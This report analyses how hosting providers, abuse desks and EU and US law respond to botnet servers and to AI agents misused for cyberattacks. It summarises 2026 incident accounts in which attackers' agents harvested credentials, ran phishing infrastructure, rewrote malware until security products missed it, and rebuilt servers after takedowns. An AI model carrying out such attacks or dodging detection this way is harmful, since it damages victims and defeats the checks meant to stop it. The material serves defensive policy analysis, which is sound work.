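ITPro's *Botnets live long and prosper, despite cyber security efforts* reports the network company Level 3's finding that command-and-control servers stayed online for an average of 38 days in early 2015. Phishing sites in Lee and colleagues' study lasted just over two days on average. A control server doesn't need to attract the public, so fewer people have a chance to notice and report it. Abuse desks also achieved less than the 38-day average suggests, since some servers went offline only because their owners updated the software and unknowingly removed the intruder.

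More recent figures cover the number of servers but not their lifetimes. Spamhaus's *Botnet Threat Update* for January to June 2026 lists 14,952 control servers, down 30% from the 21,425 in its update for the previous six months. That earlier figure was a 24% rise.

The 1,025 servers that Endgame took down in November 2025 equal about 5% of those Spamhaus found in that half-year. The two counts probably include different kinds of server, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale. The June 2026 round came in the last two weeks of the period, so it can't explain much of the fall.

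The number of botnet control servers counted over a period depends partly on how quickly hosts remove them, so a falling count does not necessarily mean progress. An attacker who always keeps 100 servers running will use about 480 in six months if each lasts 38 days, and about 1,800 if each lasts ten. Faster removal can therefore make the total go up. This may partly explain why the total rose in late 2025 even though the number of active control servers fell at nearly all the large legitimate networks that Spamhaus tracks. Arnold (2026) confirms in *Botnet Spotlight* that some heavily abused networks had started to act more effectively.

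Before that, progress had been slow. Spamhaus complained that the same networks appeared in its top 20 in every update, and most of the companies it hoped would improve were ordinary hosts with many legitimate customers. In early 2026, botnet domains fell by 90% at the Russian registrar REG.RU and rose tenfold at the Indian registrar PDR. This suggests that attackers go wherever it is easiest, although these weren't necessarily the same attackers.

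The software on these servers is also easy to replace. In early 2026, 39% of them ran tools made for security testing. The number of control servers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that criminals often pirate, fell by 68%, and Sliver became the most common tool. Sliver is free and open source, so an attacker who loses a server can download the program again.

### Cleaning up the infected computers

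After a seizure, someone still has to notify the owners of the infected computers. Shadowserver, a non-profit that passes on such warnings, used Dutch police data to trace StealC infections to 364,057 addresses on 16,477 networks in 231 countries and territories. The average network had only 22 of these addresses, so most operators have little reason to build their own system for handling these reports.

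Nine Dutch internet providers responded to this problem by setting up AbuseHUB with the registry for .nl domain names and the national research network. This clearinghouse collects reports of infected machines and passes each to the right member. Its members served over 90% of the Dutch broadband market, so a researcher with a list of infected Dutch computers could reach the providers for most of them through one channel.

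That wide coverage makes its effect on infections hard to isolate, because few Dutch providers were left out for comparison. Van Eeten and colleagues therefore also compared infections per subscriber across countries and tracked how fast infections declined. They studied several botnets because providers don't treat all infections alike. The Conficker worm, for example, infected millions of computers, but its makers never used it for a large attack, so providers had little reason to hurry. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years after defenders had taken over Conficker's control domains.

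For misused AI agents, a clearinghouse like this would help mainly when an agent sends its traffic through hijacked home computers. AbuseHUB's members could contact the owners of those computers, but someone who rents a server is a hosting provider's customer. Hosts would need their own, much faster shared channel, because an agent can finish with a server before a weekly or even a daily report arrives.

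### What made takedowns last, and whether it applies to agents

The most lasting takedowns cut attackers off from something they couldn't quickly replace. Emotet lost access to all its infected computers, and the booters on HackForums lost the place where customers found them.

An agent's server is a less valuable takedown target than a botnet's control server, because the attacker can copy the software to another machine in minutes and has no infected computers to reconnect. An attacker without a backup would still lose any target list, notes and stolen passwords stored there. An agent that installs malware on its victims' machines and directs them from one server has the same weakness as a botnet, unless it has set up a backup channel. Many agents also depend on a vendor's model, which the attacker can't copy and the hosting provider doesn't control.

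Attackers can also run short of skilled labour. Booters need people to buy domains, repair servers and deal with complaints. In conference slides on their study, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting these server managers, because the work takes some technical skill but is tedious and low in status. Many of the booter operators who quit after the first wave had probably decided that rebuilding wasn't worth the trouble. An AI agent weakens this deterrent considerably, since it can do the rebuilding itself, however tedious it is. The agents in Google's case already changed addresses by themselves. Human attackers still have to supply money and accounts, which may become scarcer than skilled labour.

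Arrests stop an operator from starting again, though Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown can have a lasting effect without them. The booter operations suggest the fear of arrest matters too, since 23 booters closed for good after a wave in which police arrested only seven people. Arrests and the fear of them should also work on people who misuse agents, provided police can identify them and have them arrested in the country where they live. An agent could keep running after its operator's arrest if nobody knew where its server was, but only until its paid hosting or model access ran out.

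After repeated takedowns, some operators give up and the rest get better at recovering. The second wave against booters came less than five months after the first and drove out no operators. An attacker with an agent can automate recovery before the first takedown, so even that one may not succeed easily. Defenders may gain more by using each seizure to learn about the people involved. After the first round of Operation Endgame, police used a seized database to trace customers of the Smokeloader botnet, which led to at least five detentions. A server running an agent could be equally useful, because it may contain the operator's instructions, details of the accounts used to pay for the model, and the names of victims who don't yet know about the theft. Deleting the server as soon as a complaint arrives destroys that evidence, so the host should disconnect it instead and, where the law allows,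 keep a copy for the police.

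## What the law requires of hosts in the European Union and the United States

A host in the United States can ignore most complaints without breaking any law, while a host in the European Union must process complaints about illegal content and can lose its protection from lawsuits if it does nothing about a well-founded one. Lawmakers in both places seem to have written these rules for published or copied material, so the rules are a poor fit for complaints about an agent's scans.

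### When a European host loses its protection

The EU's main law on hosts is the Digital Services Act. It covers any company that offers hosting to people in the EU, wherever the company is based (Council of the EU, 2022). A host with no office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, whom the authorities can hold liable. The Act keeps key ideas from an EU directive of 2000, as Keller and Barata note in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*.

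Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for what a customer stores on its machines as long as it doesn't know about illegal activity or illegal content. In a claim for damages, it also loses protection if it knows facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it stays protected only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access. The Act sets no specific deadline.

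If a host loses this protection, the victim still has to find a national or EU law that makes the host liable for its customer's actions.

Hosts can't claim the protection if they deliberately help customers break the law, for example by advertising their service as suited to illegal activity. MaxiDed would have had trouble claiming it because its merchants ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they allowed. But a host doesn't lose the protection just by letting customers stay anonymous or by knowing in general that some of them are criminals. It has to know about a specific case, and a notice is the usual way to make sure it does.

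Every host must give the public an easy electronic way to send notices. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location (such as a web address), include the sender's name and email address, and state that the sender believes the claims are accurate. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave out their names. A notice gives the host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", as it easily could with a fake bank login page.

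The host must then confirm receipt, make a timely and objective decision, and tell the sender what it decided. The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied normally did not reply to notices. A host that left valid notices unanswered today would be breaking the Act.

A host that removes content or suspends a customer must tell the customer why, including the facts and the law or contract term it relied on. It must also disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. This applies even if the host acted only under its acceptable-use policy. The explanation is due by the day the restriction starts, so a host can disconnect an attacker first and explain later that day, without giving a warning that would help the attacker move to another host.

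National regulators can approve expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose notices get priority. Only online platforms, such as social networks, that spread their users' content to the public have to give this priority. A company that rents out servers as infrastructure for other people's services generally isn't a platform under the Act, so it can put a trusted flagger's report in the same queue as everyone else's. Spamhaus got priority at the Dutch host through its blocklist, which works without any legal status.

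The Act also bans general duties to monitor customers or look for signs of illegal activity, although courts can still order a host to stop a specific infringement. A host that investigates voluntarily and in good faith doesn't lose its protection for doing so, but whatever it discovers counts as knowledge. A host that searches its own traffic for scans may therefore have to act on the results, a duty it would not have if it never searched.

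Larger hosts must publish yearly figures on the notices they received and the median time they took to act. These reports could eventually show handling times across the industry, which researchers have so far had to learn from seized records. Small companies are exempt, so the figures will exclude many of the hosts that are hardest to observe.

### A notice about a server that scans hospitals

Suppose a hospital group in Germany reports that a virtual server in France scanned forty of the group's networks overnight for remote-login services, and attaches the server's IP address and a log extract. Does this notice show illegal content?

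The Act lists cloud computing as a hosting service, so renting out a virtual server normally counts as hosting. But the host also carries the packets that the server sends, and the Act protects companies that merely carry traffic, regardless of what they know about it. A host could try to argue that this more generous rule covers the scan.

Illegal content means any information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". A scanning program and a list of hospitals stored on the server are information, and the scan is an activity. The hospital group can't see either file and knows only that the server tried to connect, but the notice may still be precise enough. The Act allows location details that suit the type of service, and an IP address with exact times should identify the server.

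It is harder to show that the scan is illegal, because that depends on national criminal law and many scans come from researchers or security companies. It is also unclear which country's law applies. An article on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that breaking the law of one arbitrary member state can't be enough, and that the usual rules for choosing between national laws should decide. An abuse desk employee can't settle these questions without a detailed legal examination, so a notice about a scan alone probably doesn't give the host knowledge in the Act's sense.

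Other evidence from the same server would make a stronger notice. The table gives a reading of the Act, not settled case law.

| What the hospital's logs show | Would the notice probably give the host knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Connection attempts to many ports | No, because the scan may be legal |
| Thousands of guessed passwords for staff accounts | Yes, unless the host has reason to think the hospital ordered a test |
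| A login with a stolen password, then copying of patient files | Yes |
| Commands that encrypt or switch off hospital systems | Yes, and the host must probably alert the police as well |

The last row involves a separate duty. A host that becomes aware of information raising even a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities. A scan alone would rarely justify that suspicion, but an intruder in an intensive care unit's systems would.

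The host can still suspend the scanning server, because most acceptable-use policies ban scanning whether or not it is a crime. The Act only requires the host to apply its terms diligently and proportionately and to give its reasons. European hosts can therefore act on the first signs of an intrusion, but they probably have no duty to. The duty becomes clear around the time the attacker starts guessing passwords or gets in, and a fast agent may do its damage only minutes later.

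### Obtaining a customer's details from another country

Victims generally can't make a host reveal who rented a server, but police and prosecutors can. Until recently, if the host was in another country, they often had to ask that country's authorities, which was slow. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets them send orders directly to a company in another member state. It covers cloud providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, according to it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*.

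*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes two kinds of order. One of them, the production order, requires a company to hand over data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. An emergency is an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, which can include an attack on critical infrastructure. A prosecutor can order the release of a customer's identity. A judge must approve an order for traffic records or stored files, and the crime must either carry a possible sentence of at least three years or be on a list of mainly computer crimes.

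A preservation order requires the company to keep data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. A prosecutor can issue one for any covered type of data, and the company must act on it immediately, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. This may be the more useful order against an agent because an attacker can delete a rented server in seconds, but it still has to arrive before the attacker or the host wipes the machine.

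Companies that don't comply with an order risk a fine of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. The country where the company has its representative enforces the order. In the summer of 2026, Salgado and colleagues warned that authorities might not know where to send orders, because many states hadn't passed the laws under which companies name a representative. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports significant gaps in the Netherlands, which has a large hosting industry. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reports that authorities had nevertheless begun to send requests by late September.

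Even the eight-hour deadline is longer than the agents in Google's case needed to collect their credentials, so these orders will mostly help to find attackers afterwards. The police also get only the data the host has. If the customer signed up with a false name and a stolen card, the police get those details and perhaps the IP addresses from which the customer logged in. If those addresses lead to a server outside the EU whose owner offers no services there, the police must again ask a foreign government for help. The EU and the United States are still negotiating an agreement on electronic evidence.

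### What American hosts have to do

No general federal law requires a host to shut down a server because a private person complains that it is scanning or attacking them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents most lawsuits that treat a host as the publisher of its customers' material, even if the host knew about the material. It is less clear whether this covers scanning, because scanning does not involve publishing anything. Even if Section 230 did not apply, a victim would still need a law that makes the host responsible for its customer's attack.

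American hosts must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, obey warrants and court orders, and refuse to serve companies under sanctions. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host doesn't have to pay damages for infringing files its customers stored if it promptly removes them after a valid notice and has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Hosts can choose not to meet these conditions, but they then have to defend copyright suits without this protection.

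The Supreme Court greatly improved those chances on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, which sells internet access, had received more than 163,000 infringement notices from a company working for the record labels. The labels argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while disconnecting customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). An appeals court ordered a new calculation of the damages, and the Supreme Court then ruled that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

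A provider is now liable for contributory copyright infringement only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The decision in *Cox v. Sony* was unanimous, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that courts should keep other grounds for liability, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports.

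*Cox* concerns copyright and an internet access provider, so it doesn't decide what a host owes the victim of a hack. It may still change how abuse desks prioritize complaints. North American hosts give copyright complaints high priority to keep their legal protection, which matters less to a host that would probably win a copyright suit without it. In principle this could free staff to handle complaints about intrusions, but it could equally lead some hosts to ignore both kinds of complaint.

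A European host that received 163,000 valid notices about files on its servers could lose its protection from liability for each file, while an American host can receive as many without becoming liable for contributory infringement, unless it encouraged the infringement or built its service for it. A marketplace like MaxiDed might be liable even under the American rule.

### The plan to identify cloud customers

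American law also doesn't generally require a cloud provider to find out who its customers are. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules that would change this for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The department published its proposal three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

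Under the proposal, American providers would have to set up a programme for identifying customers and verify the identity of foreign ones. They would have to make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report certain work on large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. The government could also impose "special measures" to restrict malicious foreigners' access to American clouds, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks* explains.

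The industry objected strongly. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said that the definition of a covered service was so vague that it could include almost anything online that lets users enter information, and that the department had no substantial evidence that the rule would work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar complaint in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), and added that foreign customers might trust American clouds less if the US government appeared to be interfering with them. Hosts would bear the costs of the rule, so they had reason to oppose it, but they were right that little public evidence supported it.

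The plan doesn't appear to have become law. A database entry for the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* listed it as proposed in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since. The part on AI models came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which the government has since repealed, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. That part was aimed at training, so it would not have applied to an attacker who rents a server to run an agent with an already trained model. The identity checks would have covered such a customer, at least if they were foreign and disclosed it.

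### What identity checks achieved in Denmark

Denmark provides some of the evidence that the American proposal lacked, though it concerns domain names. In November 2017, a study for DIFO, the organisation behind the .dk registry, found 3,075 probable scam shops on .dk names, or 6.73% of all active .dk web shops. The registry then tightened its identity checks. By the end of March 2018 the count had fallen to 475, or 1.03%, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. A later count found only 51, as Punktum dk's *We work for safety on the internet* reports. (Punktum dk is the registry's current name.)

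Before the change, the registry checked that a Danish applicant existed but, as a DIFO presentation put it, "not ... if the user is who she says she is". Afterwards, Danes had to log in with their national electronic ID, which the registry matched against official records. The registry assessed foreigners for risk and required documents only from those who looked suspicious. OpusDNS's *dk*, a guide for companies that sell domain names, notes that many foreigners still get a name without an identity check.

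An 85% fall within five months is hard to explain without the new checks. But the study had no comparison group, and the registry was reporting on its own success. The percentages imply that the total number of web shops stayed at about 46,000. Since 2,600 suspected scam shops disappeared, about 3,000 other shops must have appeared over the winter. Most were probably honest, but some may have been scam shops designed to look less suspicious.

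Some scammers presumably moved to domains outside .dk. Danish telecoms companies block 3,578 domain names under court orders, mostly for copyright infringement or illegal gambling. Only seven of these end in .dk, compared with 1,009 in .com, according to Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain*. Few illegal sites use .dk domains, but Danes can still reach many that use other domains.

Moving would be even easier for someone who runs a scanning agent than for a scam shop. The shop loses some of Danish shoppers' trust when it gives up its .dk name, but a scanner works equally well from a server in any country. If American cloud providers verified every customer and foreign ones didn't, many attackers would rent servers abroad.

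Identity checks also can't stop attackers who hijack an honest customer's machine. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of domains that spread malware belonged to legitimate owners whose sites attackers had hacked. Attackers had registered the vast majority of botnet control domains themselves, so better checks could do more against those.

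Criminals can also pass a check with a stolen identity, or pay somebody else to sign up. How hard this is depends on the check. Alrwais and colleagues found that some hosts accept a false name and address, and a scan of a stolen passport would fool many others. Denmark's national electronic ID is harder to fake, but no equivalent covers the whole world. Resellers are a further weakness because the host has to trust their checks. MaxiDed's suppliers, for example, could have verified every merchant without learning anything about the people using the servers.

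Even so, identity checks would make a lost server slower and more expensive to replace. They also give the company a ground for removal that doesn't require it to decide whether a crime was committed. Punktum dk, the .dk registry, received 120 complaints in 2025 and suspended 12 domain names, nine for inaccurate contact details and three for an obvious risk of economic crime. But customers have 30 days to prove who they are, which Punktum dk expects to cut to 10 days or less. That would still be far too slow for a server that is attacking somebody now, so a host would have to disconnect the server before checking the customer's identity.

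### False notices and legitimate scans

Disconnecting first means that some innocent customers will lose their servers. Let p be the probability that a complaint is true, H the harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and C the harm the suspension would do to an innocent customer. Suspending is better than waiting if pH > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + H).

If a wrongful suspension costs the customer $1,000 and stopping a real attack saves $9,000, the host should suspend whenever the complaint is more than 10% likely to be true. A narrower measure lowers this threshold. Blocking only the server's connections to the hospitals that complained might cost an innocent customer $50, so the host should act when the probability exceeds about 0.6%, if the block protects those hospitals equally well.

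The host bears little of H, so left alone it will probably act too rarely. But a rule that punished every delay would make hosts act too readily. Some hosts already act on false complaints written by people, and an agent could write thousands of convincing ones.

The Digital Services Act offers only limited protection against unfounded notices. The sender has to give a name and email address and affirm that the notice is accurate, but the host doesn't have to verify the name. Online platforms must stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. The Act has no such rule for other hosts, which must process every notice they receive.

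Appeal rights also depend on the type of service. All but the smallest platforms must offer a free internal appeal for at least six months, and a human has to supervise the decision. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide and can't issue a binding decision. A customer who rents an ordinary server has a right to the host's reasons but not to either of these procedures, so the remaining option may be a court. None of these routes guarantees an answer within hours, which is what a business needs when its server is taken offline.

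American copyright law has a more definite procedure. The customer can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant sues. A complainant who knowingly lies can be liable for damages. Nothing comparable exists for a false complaint about hacking, so the customer depends on a contract that the host usually wrote.

Registries have tried other safeguards. SIDN's *Fake webshops taken off line much sooner* describes how the Dutch .nl registry first removes false positives from its list of suspected fake shops, then asks registrars to check the rest and take down the fraudulent ones. Punktum dk plans to give priority to trusted flaggers, but only to public authorities that accept full legal responsibility for a wrongful suspension. This should discourage careless requests, but it also excludes private groups like Spamhaus.

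Suspending a hacked online shop's domain name to block a phishing page also cuts off the shop's visitors, and Bayer and colleagues warn that this can do more harm than good. The host or the site's operator can instead delete the phishing page and repair the software.

Legitimate security tests are a harder case because the reported activity did happen. Companies hire testers to scan their networks, guess passwords and try to break in, increasingly with the help of AI agents. The logs look like those of an attack, and the host has never seen the contract that permits the test. In the hospital example, the hospital group's management might have ordered the scan without telling the staff who run the firewall.

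A host could ask testers to register the source address, the targets and the dates before they start. When a complaint arrives, it could confirm the test by calling the hospital group on a number it found itself, not one the customer supplied, because an attacker can forge a letter of permission but would have trouble intercepting that call. Until the hospital group confirms the test, the host can block the server's connections to the hospital and leave the rest of the customer's business running.

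## Agent campaigns run from rented and hijacked cloud servers in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several companies published accounts of real attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. Some agents ran from a victim's cloud account, and others used servers the attackers had set up. In another case, the victim was a hosting provider. Most of the accounts come from companies that sell security products or AI models, and each company saw only the part of an attack that involved its own products or clients.

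### Six hours from a victim's cloud account

The attack that Google described in September began with a break-in at an organisation's cloud infrastructure. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker, who was probably after money, then built an attack system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, agent instructions and prewritten playbooks. The agents scanned for credentials, collected them and fixed technical problems without help. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the credentials as belonging to third parties, so most of the harm probably fell on people outside the organisation whose cloud the attacker was using.

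If one of those third parties had complained while the attack was running, the cloud provider would have traced the address to a genuine customer and sent a notice. The notice would have been useful, since it might have been the first the customer heard of the break-in. But a customer given 24 hours to answer could have met the deadline and still been 18 hours too late.

Suspending the customer's whole account would have stopped the agents but also shut down the victim's legitimate services. A better response would have been to block outgoing connections from the machines doing the scanning, lock the login the attacker was using, and phone the customer. A narrow block is harder when the agents keep changing addresses, because the abuse desk may close a ticket about one address while the agents are using the next. Grouping complaints by customer would help, since all the addresses belonged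 to the same organisation.

Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the campaign. It is unclear whether any target complained in time for the host to do anything.

A person still broke in and prepared the instructions. Google said in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

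### Disposable servers for espionage

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One attacker, labeled GTG-20006, ran a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones.

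The agents took over much of the work of running servers. They researched and registered domain names, configured the hosting for phishing emails, sent the emails, and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. The group then placed the malware on disposable servers, from which victims' devices downloaded it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

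This operation lasted much longer than six hours. The group spent several days just taking apart the software of a drone's vision system, and it stole email from at least eight organisations. Hosts and registrars therefore had time to act on complaints about the phishing domains and malware servers. But an attacker who uses disposable servers expects to lose them, so the group would probably have needed a few dollars and some of an agent's time to replace one.

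A host could disrupt a campaign more by using its customer records. If several servers shared payment details, login addresses or an unusual configuration, the host could suspend them together and warn other hosts. This might not identify a state-backed group, which can afford good false identities, but it would force the group to replace many servers at once.

Some of the machines belonged to other victims. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their domain records to send guests' traffic to its own servers. A guest who noticed something odd would probably have blamed the hotel. Taking down the receiving server would have interrupted the attack, but the group could have redirected the traffic to another server until the Wi-Fi company repaired its records and locked the group out.

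### Ten cloud servers and no obvious victim

Anthropic's report also covers GTG-50014, a set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One French-speaking operator used ten virtual servers at AWS to download 1.8 million Android apps from several app stores and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A separate program collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Together, the app search and the token collection supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches Anthropic associates with this operator.

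An abuse desk would have had trouble with this case because the ten servers were not attacking anyone. An app store might have noticed the heavy downloading, but the developers had nothing in their logs to report until somebody used their keys. AWS could have seen heavy incoming traffic and busy processors, but a company that checks apps for security flaws would produce the same pattern, so even a prompt and careful host would probably have left the servers alone.

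The break-ins that followed were fast. At one software company, the attackers began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another case, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Another affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

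The attackers also ran public websites, which hosts are better at dealing with. The French-speaking operator ran a shop for stolen payment-card data on a domain that imitated the French national police. Attackers in the same set posted a technology provider's stolen data on a public website to pressure it into paying. An abuse desk can open such a site and see what is wrong with it, and the French police or the technology provider would have good reason to keep complaining to the host. Removing the site with the provider's data wouldn't have recovered the data, but it could have limited how many people saw it.

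The shop's operator also carelessly exposed the address of one of their own AWS servers. An investigator who found it could have given AWS much better evidence than a firewall log. Anthropic discovered these operations because the attackers were using its models, so its report doesn't show how many similar attackers used other models or how often a hosting provider noticed first.

### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

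*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published in December, describes an intrusion that Microsoft investigated at an unnamed internet provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) gives the timing. About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, the attacker was searching subscriber records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, the attacker had put web shells, small programs that accept commands through a web page, on three more of the provider's servers. When those servers couldn't connect directly outside the network, the attacker built a relay inside it within minutes.

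The compromised servers were communicating with an address that hosted a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for penetration testing (break-ins that the target has authorised). The control panel ties the intrusion to the tool, but Microsoft couldn't tell which steps were performed by the AI and which by a person. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft believes AI sped up the work but doesn't think the evidence shows full autonomy.

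An abuse desk could not have protected the subscriber records, because a complaint would hardly have arrived within seven minutes. But the attacker kept using the same infrastructure afterwards. In about the month before Microsoft published its findings, the attacker replaced the CyberStrikeAI panel on that infrastructure with a modified version of ARTEX, another AI framework for penetration testing. Taking down the control server after the intrusion could still have disrupted the attacker's next one. It is not publicly known whether anyone reported the server to its host.

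Microsoft found similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, including ones at a government organisation, a national rail operator and a shared hosting provider. It could not link them to one operator or one control server, so taking down the known server might not have affected any of them.

ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. People who had already downloaded the program can presumably keep using it. ARTEX also remained a concern, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on defending against it and similar frameworks.

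### When the host is the victim

Mittwald, a German hosting provider used by many web agencies, suffered a break-in of its own in the autumn. It ran a server that let customers connect AI assistants to their hosting accounts through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to tools. The attacker found a flaw in that server. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, gives the company's timeline:

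| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tested the flaw |
| From 23 October | The attacker behaved like an ordinary customer, created test accounts and tried simple attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, blocked the first account and switched off the server |
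| 5 November | Mittwald locked projects with signs of an attack and suspended customer logins, remote access and new orders |
| 7 November | Customers could log in again |
| Night before 12 November | Attackers exploited a flaw in the company's website, and Mittwald shut off customer logins again |
| 13 November | Customers regained access |

The attacker spent eight days in the system unnoticed and compromised 56 customer projects. They stole session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in, and could use each token to reach every project that user could access. After the second attack, Mittwald said it had found no sign of access to its internal systems.

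The evidence that the attacker used AI is thin. Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, pointed to the attacker's speed, with some steps in the company's logs only seconds apart. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the company gave no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked how it could rule out ordinary scripts, which are just as fast. The case is still relevant to agents because the attacker abused a service built for AI assistants, but it is weak evidence of how attacking agents behave.

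The case shows that an attacker can be a host's customer without the host receiving any complaints. A waiting period for new accounts would probably have achieved little, since the attacker already had accounts and took several days to prepare. Closer monitoring of what new accounts did with the AI connection might have helped more.

Mittwald's response also shows how to contain an attack without taking every customer offline. During the second attack, Mittwald closed the routes for managing hosting accounts but kept customers' websites and mailboxes running. A cloud provider could do something similar for a customer whose account an attacker has hijacked, if it can separate the customer's normal services from the attacker's machines.

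### What a removal is worth against a fast attack

The averted-harm formula from the phishing section, max(0, 1 − T/L), gives a rough estimate of the share of harm hosts could have prevented. L is how long the attack would have lasted, and T is the time from its start to the removal of its server. If the agents in Google's case had collected credentials at an even rate for six hours, removing the server after two hours would have averted two-thirds of the harm, and removing it after four hours would have averted one-third.

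The Dutch host took a median of 27.5 hours just to notify customers about control servers and DDoS attacks, when it notified them at all. A removal after that long would have prevented nothing. The table applies the same three removal times to attacks of other lengths.

| Length of attack | Similar case | Removal after 2 hours | After 4 hours | After 27.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Google's credential theft | 67% | 33% | 0% |
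| 10 hours | A company network that agents searched for code and passwords | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 34 hours | Theft of login tokens by a ShinyHunters affiliate | 94% | 88% | 19% |
| 12 days | The longest-running case in a Unit 42 study | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 3 weeks | Attacks that used one stolen AI key | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

The ten-hour case comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attack took slightly under ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks for the same work. A host that took 27.5 hours to act would have averted 92% of the harm if the attack had run at human speed, but none of the harm from the agents. John Hultquist of Google expects criminals to choose attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". Such attacks would work well against an abuse desk because, as in this case, they could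 finish before the host acts.

Netcraft advertises a median of 33 minutes for phishing takedowns. By the formula, a removal that fast would have averted 91% of the harm in the six-hour case. But this would require a complainant who notices the attack almost immediately and an abuse desk that gives a scan the same attention as a fake bank page.

The formula assumes that harm accumulates evenly, which is plausible for agents that collect credentials from one target after another. But at the internet provider, the attacker reached the subscriber records in seven minutes, so removing the control server two hours later would have prevented much less harm than the formula suggests. When an attacker spends days preparing and steals the data at the end, removing the server before then can prevent more harm than the formula suggests.

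A campaign can also last longer than the time its agent spends working. In one of Unit 42's cases, the agent was active for 140 minutes spread over two days. Disconnecting its server between sessions could have prevented everything the agent did on the second day. When an attacker pauses to sleep or choose the next target, the abuse desk has more time to act.

Longer campaigns often consist of many short break-ins. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes one in which human operators ran 25 AI-assisted operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Suppose all 25 had depended on one server and its host had removed it after the fifth. The removal would have done little for the first five victims, but it could have prevented the other 20 operations unless the attackers had a replacement server.

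### When the agent can set up the next server

If the attacker can re-host, removing a server stops the attack only until a replacement is running. Suppose an agent has six hours of scanning to do and hosts remove each of its servers after two hours. It needs three servers, one after another, so it finishes after six hours plus the time needed to bring up two replacements. If hosts remove each server after 30 minutes, it needs twelve servers and finishes after six hours plus the time needed to bring up eleven replacements.

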